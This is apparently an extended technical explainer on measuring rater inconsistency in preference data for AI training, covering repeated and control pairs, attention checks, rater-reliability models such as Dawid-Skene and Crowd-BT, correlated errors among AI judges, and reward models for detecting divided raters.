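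On the three uncontested pairs, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. If choices contained much noise unrelated to the strength of preference, people should have been less consistent on these pairs too. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. On contested pairs, a person's choices were less stable when that person's weights gave the two patients closer scores, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the difference in scores.

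Haste probably doesn't explain the changes. On the pair that split 53 to 47, answers that went against a person's usual choice took an average of 13.7 seconds, while the others took 9.1.

A single value of s for all pairs is therefore a poor assumption for preference data, which mixes obvious pairs with close ones. Clayton and colleagues found that self-agreement hardly varied between pairs, but they assembled their profiles at random, so few pairs would have been easy for everyone. Self-agreement of 75% on difficult pairs isn't in itself a sign of bad raters, since attentive people often do no better.

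### Repeated ratings in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing AI datasets. Both contain scores on a scale of about 100 points instead of choices between two responses. In PRISM, the researchers found 136 cases in which one person had scored items with nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart, about a fifth of all such pairs of items. That figure overstates inconsistency, because in more than half of the 136 cases the person was scoring two different responses. The prompt, the response and the chatbot were all the same in 44 cases, which the researchers sorted by hand:

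| Reading | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion ("non-attitude") | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot ("constructed preference") | 14 | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Failure of the rating process ("measurement artifact") | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
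| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores had changed, so the table can't show how common each reading is among ordinary labels. A score can also change without the preference changing. Someone who scores an answer 63 one day and 85 the next might prefer it to the alternative on both days.

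In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people scored how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. The rate was 5.0% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24.2% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0.

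Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain these patterns. PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and the rest gave sensible scores to clear-cut prompts. In PRISM, the kind of inconsistency depended on the content. All 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges were non-attitudes, while most cases on value-laden topics were constructed preferences.

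The PRISM argument is partly circular, because the researchers used the type of content to help decide which category each case belonged in. People may also pay least attention to greetings, which offer little to judge. The PluriHarms argument is better, but passing an attention check doesn't mean a person read every later prompt. The reactor prompts provide some independent support. The first version scored 14.9 points higher on average, and random clicking would not favor one wording, so the wording probably mattered. On a pair about security research, the average scores were only 1.1 points apart, but 22.2% of people scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart, and inattention could explain much of that spread.

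The paper also reports that filtering out the more inconsistent half of the raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured inconsistency without repeated items, by comparing how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's scores. A careful rater who separates mild privacy questions from serious ones could look inconsistent on this measure.

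The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the filter changed whose standards counted. In simulations that drew five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Filtering can therefore change labels substantially, but these results don't show that the filtered labels are better.

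### Planning the repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that gives only a rough estimate of each rater's self-agreement. If a rater's true self-agreement is 75%, the result from 20 repeats can be off by 19 percentage points in either direction. With 100 repeats, the margin falls to about 8 points.

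Random repeats measure how consistent raters are in general, but they rarely include any particular near-even pair. To understand near-even splits, a project team should also ask the original raters to judge some of those pairs again.

### Obvious pairs

Low self-agreement can't distinguish an indifferent rater from one who isn't reading, because both choose more or less at random. Pairs with an obvious answer help separate them, since an indifferent rater still gets those right. The earlier example, in which one response has three vegetarian dinners and the other has two and a chicken curry, would work well. If raters choose the curry in 4 of 100 judgments, the lapse rate is about 8%, because random clicking also produces about four correct answers.

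The kidney study shows how to use this estimate. People departed from their usual choice on uncontested pairs at most 1% of the time, so the lapse rate was at most about 2%. Lapses at that rate can explain only about one point of the 12% to 14% on contested pairs. The estimate describes cleaned data, however, because the researchers had discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check. (Those checks offered a patient who would supposedly lose years of life from the transplant.)

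The lapse rate also helps interpret self-agreement on near-even pairs. Suppose the lapse rate on obvious pairs is 10%. Raters with firm preferences would then give the opposite answer 5% of the time, and their self-agreement would be 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Raters choosing at random would agree with themselves 50% of the time. If self-agreement on near-even pairs is 70%, about half the judgments look firm and half look random. The random judgments may come from indifference, or from attentive raters who can't see an important difference.

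This calculation assumes that raters skip reading as often on near-even pairs as on obvious ones. Control pairs should therefore match the other pairs in length and appearance. A rater who reads two short answers about dinner may still skip reading 800 words of tax advice.

Twenty obvious pairs are enough to detect a rater who clicks at random half the time, because that rater has only a 0.3% chance of getting them all right. A rater who clicks at random 10% of the time has a 36% chance of a perfect score, so lower rates of random clicking are easier to estimate for the whole pool of raters than for one person.

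### Identical pairs

An identical pair shows the same response twice. If the form has a tie button, every choice of a winner is an invented preference. Taste researchers call this a placebo pair. They serve two samples of the same product and count how many people still report a preference. This count gives a baseline for interpreting real pairs.

Suppose 40% of raters pick a winner between identical responses, 20% for each side. The invented figures below show how two real pairs would compare:

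| Pair | Chose A | Tie | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical responses | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| First real pair | 21% | 59% | 20% |
| Second real pair | 42% | 17% | 41% |

Raters treated the first real pair almost exactly like two copies of the same text, which supports indifference unless they missed a difference between the texts. They expressed a preference far more often on the second pair than on the baseline, so many of them probably saw a difference but disagreed about which text was better.

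If the form forces a choice, identical pairs can't reveal invented preferences, because everyone has to invent one. They still show whether raters favor the response in a particular position.

Two identical paragraphs look like a mistake, unlike two identical cups of juice in a taste test, so a project can instead use two wordings of the same short answer, such as the two sentences about Canberra. The changes must be small, because Ghafouri and colleagues' reactor prompts suggest that people can react to wording even when the request is the same. AI judges can too, as in the earlier test where GPT-5.5 usually preferred whichever version had citations.

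### Swapped order

Repeating a pair in the opposite order tests whether a rater is choosing a response or a position. A rater who always clicks the left side will pick the same response every time if the order stays the same, and never if it is reversed.

Clayton and colleagues randomly varied the order in three surveys and report in their appendix that self-agreement was 2 to 3 percentage points lower when the profiles swapped sides. If people who always choose the same side caused the whole drop, they would make up only 2% to 3% of respondents. A separate statistical test found signs of small order effects in most of the eight repeated studies.

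Position bias is a bigger problem with AI judges, as Jha's test of three models showed. Repeating a pair in the same order may not reveal it at all, because a model can give the same biased answer every time.

High self-agreement is also weaker evidence of a real preference in a model than in a person. Jenke and King gave one of their surveys to 1,500 respondents they had simulated with Anthropic's Claude to match the human sample. The simulated respondents changed their answers much less often than the people did, but this consistency doesn't show whether they represented those people's preferences correctly.

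For AI judges, the simplest approach is to run every pair in both orders. If the judge's choice changes with the order, the project should record a position-dependent judgment, not a tie. For human raters, randomizing the order and swapping it on repeats is enough.

### Attention checks

Attention checks are questions that only an inattentive person should get wrong. Clayton and colleagues told people to select "somewhat agree" in one check and asked whether M comes before L in the alphabet in another. Unlike a pair with an obvious answer, these checks don't involve the rater's actual task.

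People who fail a check may choose less consistently, but the evidence is mixed. In one of Clayton and colleagues' online studies, people who passed repeated 81% of their choices after a week, compared with 69% for those who failed, but this result wasn't reliable. In another study with three repeated questions, those who failed agreed with their earlier answers less often on the first question but more often on the other two. Only 25 people had failed, so chance could explain either result.

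Jenke and King found that the share of people who passed ranged from about 30% to nearly 100% across six common checks, so the choice of check largely determines how many people a project excludes. When people answered checks at both the start and end of a survey, their pass or fail results were about as unstable as their answers to ordinary questions. Jenke and King also cite research suggesting that trick questions make people suspicious and lead them to treat the rest of the survey as a game.

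They recommend asking people how preoccupied they were with other concerns just before they started. Only 6.2% changed their answer to this question by the end of the survey. Of the people who weren't preoccupied at all, 21% changed their other choices, and the rate was 13 percentage points higher among very preoccupied people. The question could work for volunteers, but paid raters would soon learn to answer "not at all" if they lost work by admitting to worries.

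Any filter can also change whose preferences the data represent. In Jenke and King's surveys, younger people were more preoccupied and changed their answers more often, so strict filtering would shift the results toward older people's tastes. A failed check is a good reason to look at a rater's obvious pairs and repeats rather than discard all their labels.

### Judge the pair again under better conditions

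Raters can do well on repeats and control pairs and still miss an important difference. Someone comparing two backup scripts may not notice that one deletes files unsafely, and may choose it both times because its comments are clearer. The same person would pass every control pair, because the differences there are obvious. To find out whether a near-even split hides a difference that raters missed, a project can collect new judgments and give raters more time, a way to run the code, or help checking facts.

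Jenke and King randomly gave people two, four, six, eight seconds or unlimited time for each choice. With two seconds, about half the people changed their answer when the question was repeated, as expected from random choice. With six seconds, 26% did. In other surveys without a time limit, the figure leveled off at about 22% once people had spent around ten seconds on the question.

Extra time therefore helps people who were too rushed to read but may do little for those who have already read everything. The ten-second figure applies to a short table, and two long chatbot answers would need several minutes. For the backup scripts, running them on a test folder with a simulated copying failure would probably help more than another hour of reading.

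A fair test assigns raters at random to the usual conditions or the better ones. Suppose the first script gets 50 of 100 votes under the usual conditions and 70 of 100 when raters can run both scripts. The 20-point difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten votes in each group, the same difference would be smaller than its standard error. Projects with few votes per pair can pool similar pairs and count how often each group chooses the response that passes an independent check.

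The help given to raters must treat both responses equally. A note that lists the errors in only one script would push votes toward the other, even if both had serious flaws. Raters should be able to run the same tests on each script, or see fact-checks of every important claim in both answers.

Repeating some pairs within each group makes the results more informative:

| Vote under better conditions | Self-agreement | Most likely reading |
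|---|---|---|
| Moves clearly toward one response | Any | The original raters missed a difference or were rushed |
| Stays near even | Rises to a high level | Raters firmly disagree, and poor conditions had obscured it |
| Stays near even | Stays near 50% | Indifference, or a difference that is still hidden |

If the vote shifts after raters get help, the original split was not indifference, because the raters had not yet fully considered both responses. An unchanged vote suggests indifference only to the extent that the help could have exposed a difference between the responses. For example, running the backup scripts only on a folder that copies successfully would leave the vote tied even if the scripts handle failed copies differently.

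## Estimate each rater's reliability from shared pairs

Control pairs and repeats require extra judgments, but if several people judged the same ordinary pairs, a project can also estimate each rater's reliability from labels it already has. A careless rater agrees with the others only about half the time, even on pairs where nearly everyone else makes the same choice, while an attentive rater's choices approach an even split only when the pair is close.

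Raters' reliability is better estimated with a statistical model that also estimates how close each pair is than by counting how often each rater agrees with the majority. Counting penalizes raters who happened to get close pairs, and the majority includes the careless votes.

### An error table for each rater

Dawid and Skene published the oldest of these models in 1979. It assumes that each pair has a true answer nobody observes, such as "A", "tie" or "B". Each rater has an error table, in which C(t, k) is the probability of answering k when the truth is t. A rater who avoids committing, for example, has high values in the "tie" column. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the model to preference data and fit it by alternating two steps:

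1. Keep the tables fixed and work out how probable each true answer is for each pair. The probability of t is proportional to the overall share of pairs with answer t, times C(t, k) for each answer k that the pair received.
2. Keep those probabilities fixed and recalculate the tables. C(t, k) becomes the share of the rater's answers that were k, with each pair weighted by the probability that its true answer is t. The overall shares are then the averages of these probabilities over all pairs.

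The steps repeat until the numbers settle. Suppose there are no ties, and A and B are equally common. One rater who is right 90% of the time votes A, and two raters who are right half the time vote B. The two B votes don't affect the probability, so A is 90% likely to be correct even though B won the vote.

Each row of a table must sum to 1. The votes alone can't determine which true answer is A and which is B, because swapping the two throughout, along with the matching rows of every table, fits the votes equally well. Starting from the majority vote usually settles this, provided most raters do better than chance. Enough raters must also label the same pairs. With two possible answers, two raters' votes supply three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns. Three raters supply seven frequencies for seven unknowns.

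The model is weak on near-even splits because it doesn't include a reward gap. It gives a rater the same error rate on every pair with the same true answer, however obvious that answer is. Huang and colleagues argue that joint fitting avoids penalizing raters who labeled many ambiguous pairs. The tie category helps, but a careful rater who mostly judged narrow wins will still look worse than an equally careful one who judged easy pairs.

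### A chance of following the true order

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, adds the gap. As Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, present it,

P(rater chooses A) = h × sigmoid(gap) + (1 − h) × sigmoid(−gap).

Here h is the probability that the rater follows the true order. At h = 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At h = 1/2, the rater answers at random, and at h = 0, the rater answers as if every gap were reversed. Above 1/2, the formula is the earlier lapse-rate model with a separate lapse rate of 2 × (1 − h) for each rater, so an h of 0.9 means that 20% of the rater's answers are random.

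The scores need a fixed average, usually zero. They also need a direction again, because flipping the sign of every score and replacing every h with 1 − h leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Shejole and colleagues note that Chen's method takes its starting reliabilities from questions with known answers, so control pairs can set the direction.

When comparisons are sparse, a response that won its only comparison would get an infinite score. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes Chen's remedy, which adds an imaginary response and an imaginary perfect rater who judges that it wins once and loses once against each real response.

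### A temperature for each rater

The third model gives each rater a sensitivity g, which is 1 divided by that rater's temperature:

P(rater chooses A) = sigmoid(g × gap).

A rater with a g of zero chooses at random, and one with a high g reliably notices small gaps. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, prefer this model for AI judges, which seldom reverse their answers but differ in how well they distinguish close responses. Crowd-BT better describes a person who reads most pairs and clicks through the rest without reading them.

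As with a single temperature, the votes don't determine the unit of the scores. Shejole and colleagues fix it by centering the scores on zero and setting their root-mean-square to 1. Xu and colleagues make the scores sum to zero and the g values multiply to 1. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, suggest setting the average g to 1. These choices affect the units but not the ranking.

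Xu and colleagues also prove that the model needs at least one real difference between the scores. If every gap were zero, all raters would choose at random, and their labels would not reveal their sensitivity. For the same reason, a truly even pair provides no information about the raters who labeled it. The model estimates their sensitivity from other pairs, mostly those with clear winners.

### Three raters and three pairs

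In this invented example, Ana, Ben and Cal each judge three pairs ten times, with long enough breaks to forget their earlier answers. Ana and Ben read carefully, and Cal clicks at random. The table shows how many times each rater chose the first response and the gaps that the temperature model estimates.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cal | Share of all votes | Gap, equal raters | Gap after one round | Final gap |
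|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 5 | 5 | 6 | 53% | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Moderate | 7 | 7 | 3 | 57% | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Obvious | 9 | 9 | 6 | 80% | 1.39 | 2.22 | 2.21 |

The calculation starts with a g of 1 for everyone, so the gaps are the log odds of the pooled votes. With those gaps held fixed, the best-fitting g is 1.69 for Ana and Ben and 0.20 for Cal. Dividing by 1.69 keeps Ana's g at 1, which fixes the unit, and lowers Cal's to 0.12. Refitting the gaps with these g values gives the "after one round" column. Further rounds lower Cal's g to 0.04, so his votes barely affect the gaps.

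In the pooled votes, the close and moderate pairs both look like near-even splits. After the model down-weights Cal, it predicts that a careful rater would choose the first response 50% of the time on the close pair and 70% on the moderate one. The moderate pair looked near-even only because Cal happened to vote against the others. His six votes out of ten on the obvious pair were the strongest evidence that he was unreliable.

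### How much the models help

Reliability models help most when the rater pool contains many careless people. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, tested a model called BBQ, in which a rater makes an informed judgment with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. In effect, this is Crowd-BT without reversed raters. BBQ weights each vote by the probability that it was informed:

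weight = q × y / (q × y + (1 − q) / 2),

where y is the probability that the current scores give to that vote. For a rater with a q of 0.8, a vote for a 90% favorite gets a weight of 0.88, and a vote against it gets only 0.44. Votes on an even pair get 0.8 either way.

One of their datasets contains comparisons of images from 28 compression systems. Some of the raters were screened for eyesight and display quality. They resampled the raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method's top-ranked system matched the top system on the official leaderboard of an image-compression competition.

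| Raters | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

Screening the raters helped more than any change of model. BBQ's advantage over Crowd-BT probably comes from its priors and fitting method, since the two models describe raters in nearly the same way. BBQ barely improved the full rankings, whose rank correlation with the leaderboard was 0.843 with unscreened raters, compared with 0.837 for the plain model.

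Shejole and colleagues found equally modest gains on real data for their version of the temperature model. They tested it on 250,249 judgments by 4,091 people about which of two faces is older. The plain Bradley-Terry model ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly and theirs 79.21%. But the people who built the dataset had already removed raters who failed on pairs with large age differences, so few careless raters remained. Shejole and colleagues also added artificial raters, up to 44% of the pool, who clicked at random, favored one side or reversed their answers. With these raters included, the plain model did much worse, while the reliability models still performed well.

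Two groups of researchers found that modeling the raters helps, but their results differ on which model is best. Both used versions of the same data, in which 624 people compared the reading difficulty of texts. Shejole and colleagues report a rank correlation with the official reading levels of 0.341 for plain Bradley-Terry, 0.370 for their own model and 0.378 for Crowd-BT. Xie and colleagues report 0.340 for plain Bradley-Terry, 0.354 for Crowd-BT and up to 0.375 for a model with rater-specific precision, their name for g. They also prove that when raters differ in precision, estimating each rater's precision gives less variable scores than treating all raters alike, assuming a large amount of data and a correct model.

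### A tie category in preference data

Huang and colleagues tested the error-table model on chatbot training data, using 10,461 MultiPref pairs labeled by 227 raters and 11,824 HelpSteer2 pairs. The share of MultiPref pairs classified as ties rose from 12.3% when every rater counted equally to 29.0% with the model. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 11.7% to 31.9%.

These extra ties are not evidence of indifference, because the model fits its "tie" category to the pattern of answers. If raters often split between A and B on some group of pairs, the tie row of their tables can come to describe those splits. The model could then put pairs that raters firmly disagree on in the same category as pairs of equally good answers.

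Dropping the ties and giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed improved training. For a Llama model trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model, the length-adjusted win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Without the reliability estimates, the win rate was 35.8%, so the estimates account for most of the gain. Some other comparisons showed little change or a small loss.

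The HelpSteer2 result needs a different explanation, because that dataset doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as if it were one person, so the model could not have learned that "rater 3" was a particular careless person.

### Sensitivity among AI judges

Xu and colleagues applied the temperature model to AI judges comparing chatbots. In one pool of eight judges, g ranged from 0.05 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 3.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. The pool's rankings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with a reference ranking when the model estimated each judge's g, and 0.83 when it treated the judges as equal. This comparison favors estimating g, because the reference came from the same model, also with estimated g, fitted to more data. A comparison with human votes on Chatbot Arena is more convincing. Estimating g raised that correlation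 from 0.970 to 0.996.

Ignoring differences between judges can also make a ranking look too certain. In simulations, the plain model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates. Xu and colleagues caution that g measures how closely a judge follows the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is correct.

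### Too few judgments per rater

Reliability estimates are unstable for raters who judged few pairs. In the example, Cal made 30 judgments, and his g has a standard error of about 0.27 even if the gaps are known exactly, so he could plausibly be half as sensitive as Ana. Huang and colleagues' reliability scores for MultiPref average each rater's chance of a correct answer over the three categories, so random clicking would score 0.33. A few raters scored below 0.4, mostly because they had labeled too little for the model to estimate their tables reliably.

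The usual remedy is to pull uncertain estimates toward the group average. If sensitivities in the pool average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, Cal's estimate would move from 0.04 to about 0.38. If he kept clicking at random, further judgments would move it back down. *PEBS* (2026) uses this kind of shrinkage to adjust a reward model's scores for each rater.

*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of emotion understanding, puts a prior on each annotator's reliability and estimates that reliability jointly with a Rao-Kupper tie threshold. All annotators share one threshold, so a cautious annotator who readily calls ties could look unreliable.

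Sparse data hurts error tables most because they have so many entries to estimate. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) compared ways of combining five AI judges' ratings of news summaries. With 1,600 summaries, Dawid-Skene and a model with one sensitivity per judge had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.555 and 0.556. With 50 summaries, the correlations fell to 0.529 and 0.550, and a plain average scored 0.526.

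Ahn also offers a way to predict whether weighting is worthwhile. The method averages each judge's correlations with the other judges, then divides the standard deviation of those averages by their mean. In 60 random panels, the gain from weighting tended to rise with this ratio, with rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.61 on two datasets.

### Agreement is not the same as care

All these models treat agreement with other raters as a sign of reliability. Suppose Dee replaces Cal and consistently prefers what Ana and Ben reject, choosing the first response 5, 3 and 1 times out of ten. On the moderate pair, her votes are identical to Cal's. If g can't be negative, the model sets hers to zero and ignores her votes. If it can, her g is −1 and the model counts each of her votes as a vote for the other response, so her stable minority taste makes the majority's preference look stronger.

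Reversing votes can make sense if the pairs have known correct answers. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, shows that a judge who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, and that only a judge at exactly 50% adds nothing. Li therefore advises keeping weak AI judges when labeled pairs are available to learn their biases. Matters of taste have no correct answer that would justify reversing Dee's votes.

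*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) instead bases reliability on how consistent each rater is over time and across changes in wording and order. On the obvious pair, Dee would repeat her own answer about 82% of the time and Cal about 52%, so this measure would distinguish them.

Errors that raters share are harder to fix. If everyone misses the unsafe deletion in the backup script, their votes split evenly, and a gap of zero between the two scripts fits those votes perfectly, whatever the raters' sensitivities are. Learning each rater's sensitivity from other pairs doesn't help, because low attention on this pair still produces the same votes as a small gap. If most raters prefer the unsafe script for its tidy comments, the one person who spots the flaw gets a lower reliability estimate for disagreeing.

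AI judges share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation).

The ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

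Better weighting doesn't solve this problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI judges label whether one sentence follows from the other in 1,000 pairs, and compared their labels with the majority answer of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Across four datasets, Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

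## Separate firm disagreement and incomparable responses from indifference

A reliability model would ignore or reverse Dee's votes. If half the pool shared her tastes, votes would split evenly, and a project that recorded those splits as ties would discard real preferences. To distinguish firm disagreement or incomparability from indifference, a project needs evidence about individual raters, about slightly edited responses, or both.

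### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets whose publishers had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and four raters compared the responses in each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Its three to five raters per pair scored each response from 1 to 5 rather than comparing the two, so the researchers treated a one-point difference in a rater's scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a clear one.

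In one study, a pair counted as "diverging" if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference. That included 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. A three-to-one vote also counted, so not all of these pairs were near-even splits.

The researchers then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of the divergence. A pair could have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

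| Cause | What raters seem to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too risky to answer | 16% | 0% |
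| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Creative writing, such as a recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether a chatbot can do what the user asked | 4% | 4% |

To check the list, three of the researchers separately coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated here with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

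### Taste or error

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes, with more than 75% of it influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity and how raters interpret vague prompts. They may be right, but they assigned the causes by reading the responses, without consulting the raters, so their evidence doesn't establish it.

The coders also knew that raters had disagreed on every pair. Almost any two chatbot answers differ in length or layout, so someone looking for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one. A better test would mix in pairs on which raters agreed and hide which were which. If coders also marked 38% of the agreed pairs for verbosity, verbosity would not explain much of the disagreement. The coders' agreement with each other shows only that they noticed the same differences, which may not have swayed the raters.

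The list also has no entry for careless raters. The "errors" row covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts. Zhang and colleagues note that raters can struggle to detect such mistakes, so the row probably includes some hidden differences. If a rater clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short answer, the coders would most likely have attributed the disagreement to verbosity.

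Modest noise can produce many diverging pairs. If all raters shared the same tastes and each picked the better response 90% of the time, four raters would still fail to be unanimous on 34% of pairs. That figure isn't directly comparable with MultiPref's 39%, because it ignores ties and slight preferences, but it shows that the 39% is weak evidence that raters' tastes differ.

The raters' stated strength of preference somewhat supports the interpretation that their tastes differ. In the test data, raters on both sides reported a clear preference in 74 of the 178 diverging MultiPref pairs (15% of all MultiPref test pairs) and 69 of the 147 diverging HelpSteer2 pairs (12% of all HelpSteer2 test pairs). These pairs are the best candidates for firm disagreement.

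### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary reward models detect when raters are divided. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley-Terry model on the majority's choices and another on every individual vote, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then measured how strongly each model favored one response on pairs held out of training. The table shows the average probability that the MultiPref models gave to the higher-scoring response in each pair, so the lowest possible value is 50%.

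| Test pairs | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Raters diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Raters diverged, with clear preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% |

The majority-trained model predicted equally strong preferences whether raters disagreed or agreed. It also favored one response by about two to one when most raters had called a tie. Training on every vote made all the model's predictions less confident. Its 66% prediction for diverging pairs is reasonable, because a three-to-one vote is 75% and a two-to-two vote is 50%. But the model gave almost the same figure to pairs on which nobody opposed the winner. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on every vote separated the two groups slightly better, with 71.8% for agreed winners and 67.8% for diverging pairs.

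A near-zero score for the difference between two responses is therefore a poor way to find pairs that divide annotators. AI judges are no better at finding them. With a widely used judging prompt, an AI judge named a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed on a winner.

Zhang and colleagues address this with a Gaussian reward model like those described earlier, with a mean and a spread for each response, but they train it on the raters' full answers instead of only on which response won. In the model, a rater calls a tie if the two rewards differ by less than 0.5, reports a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and reports a clear one beyond that. They train the model to match the share of raters who gave each answer. The two rewards can also rise and fall together, more so when many raters called a tie.

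The fixed cutoffs supply the unit that plain votes lack. Both of the pairs below have a mean difference of zero, so their votes split evenly, but the model expects very different answers:

| Spread of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Clear preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | Under 1% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

The researchers used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to measure how well a model detects strongly diverging pairs. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more likely to diverge than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5.

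| Model | MultiPref AUROC | MultiPref accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority choices | 0.458 | 66.3% | 0.482 | 68.3% |
| Mean and spread, trained on wins only | 0.549 | 53.3% | 0.573 | 57.4% |
| Mean and spread, trained on full answers | 0.615 | 66.4% | 0.582 | 68.4% |
| Predicted shares of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.648 | 65.9% |

The paper's main reported gain of 0.16 is the rise in AUROC from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref, and the best HelpSteer2 model improved by about the same amount. Some of the MultiPref gain only makes up for a baseline that was worse than guessing, which would score 0.5. A model with an AUROC of 0.615 ranks a divided pair above an undivided one about 62 times in 100. This could help a project decide which pairs to send to more raters first, but it is far too weak to label any one pair as divided.

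### Finding groups of raters

If firm disagreement comes from groups with different tastes, it would help to identify those groups, but you can't do that with one comparison per person, however many people vote. Suppose a question has a short, a medium and a long answer. Half the raters like length and value the three answers at −2, 0 and 2. The other half dislike it just as much and value them at 2, 0 and −2. On any pair of these answers, the two groups' votes cancel out, giving the same 50/50 split as if nobody cared about length.

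Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this kind of mirror-image population to prove that one comparison per person does not determine how tastes are distributed. Their solution is to show three responses and ask for the best one. In the length example, the choices would be:

| Raters | Short | Medium | Long |
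|---|---|---|---|
| Like length | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| Dislike length | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Both groups together | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
| Indifferent to length | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The shortage of votes for the medium answer reveals the two groups. More generally, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an earlier econometric result that choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of tastes. The result requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, the options to vary enough, and people's tastes to be unrelated to which options they see.

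Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a similar result for a model in which people who like one response also tend to like certain others. If all the responses have the same average reward, every pair splits evenly regardless of these correlations, but the correlations can be recovered from best-of-three choices. Every two responses have to appear together many times, so the number of judgments needed grows with the square of the number of responses. That is manageable for 30 chatbots, which form 435 pairs, but not for a training set with tens of thousands of answers.

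Best-of-three choices still don't show that the groups are stable. If every rater's taste for length changed at random from one day to the next, a single choice from each would produce the same 44%, 12% and 44% split. Testing for stability would require asking the same raters again.

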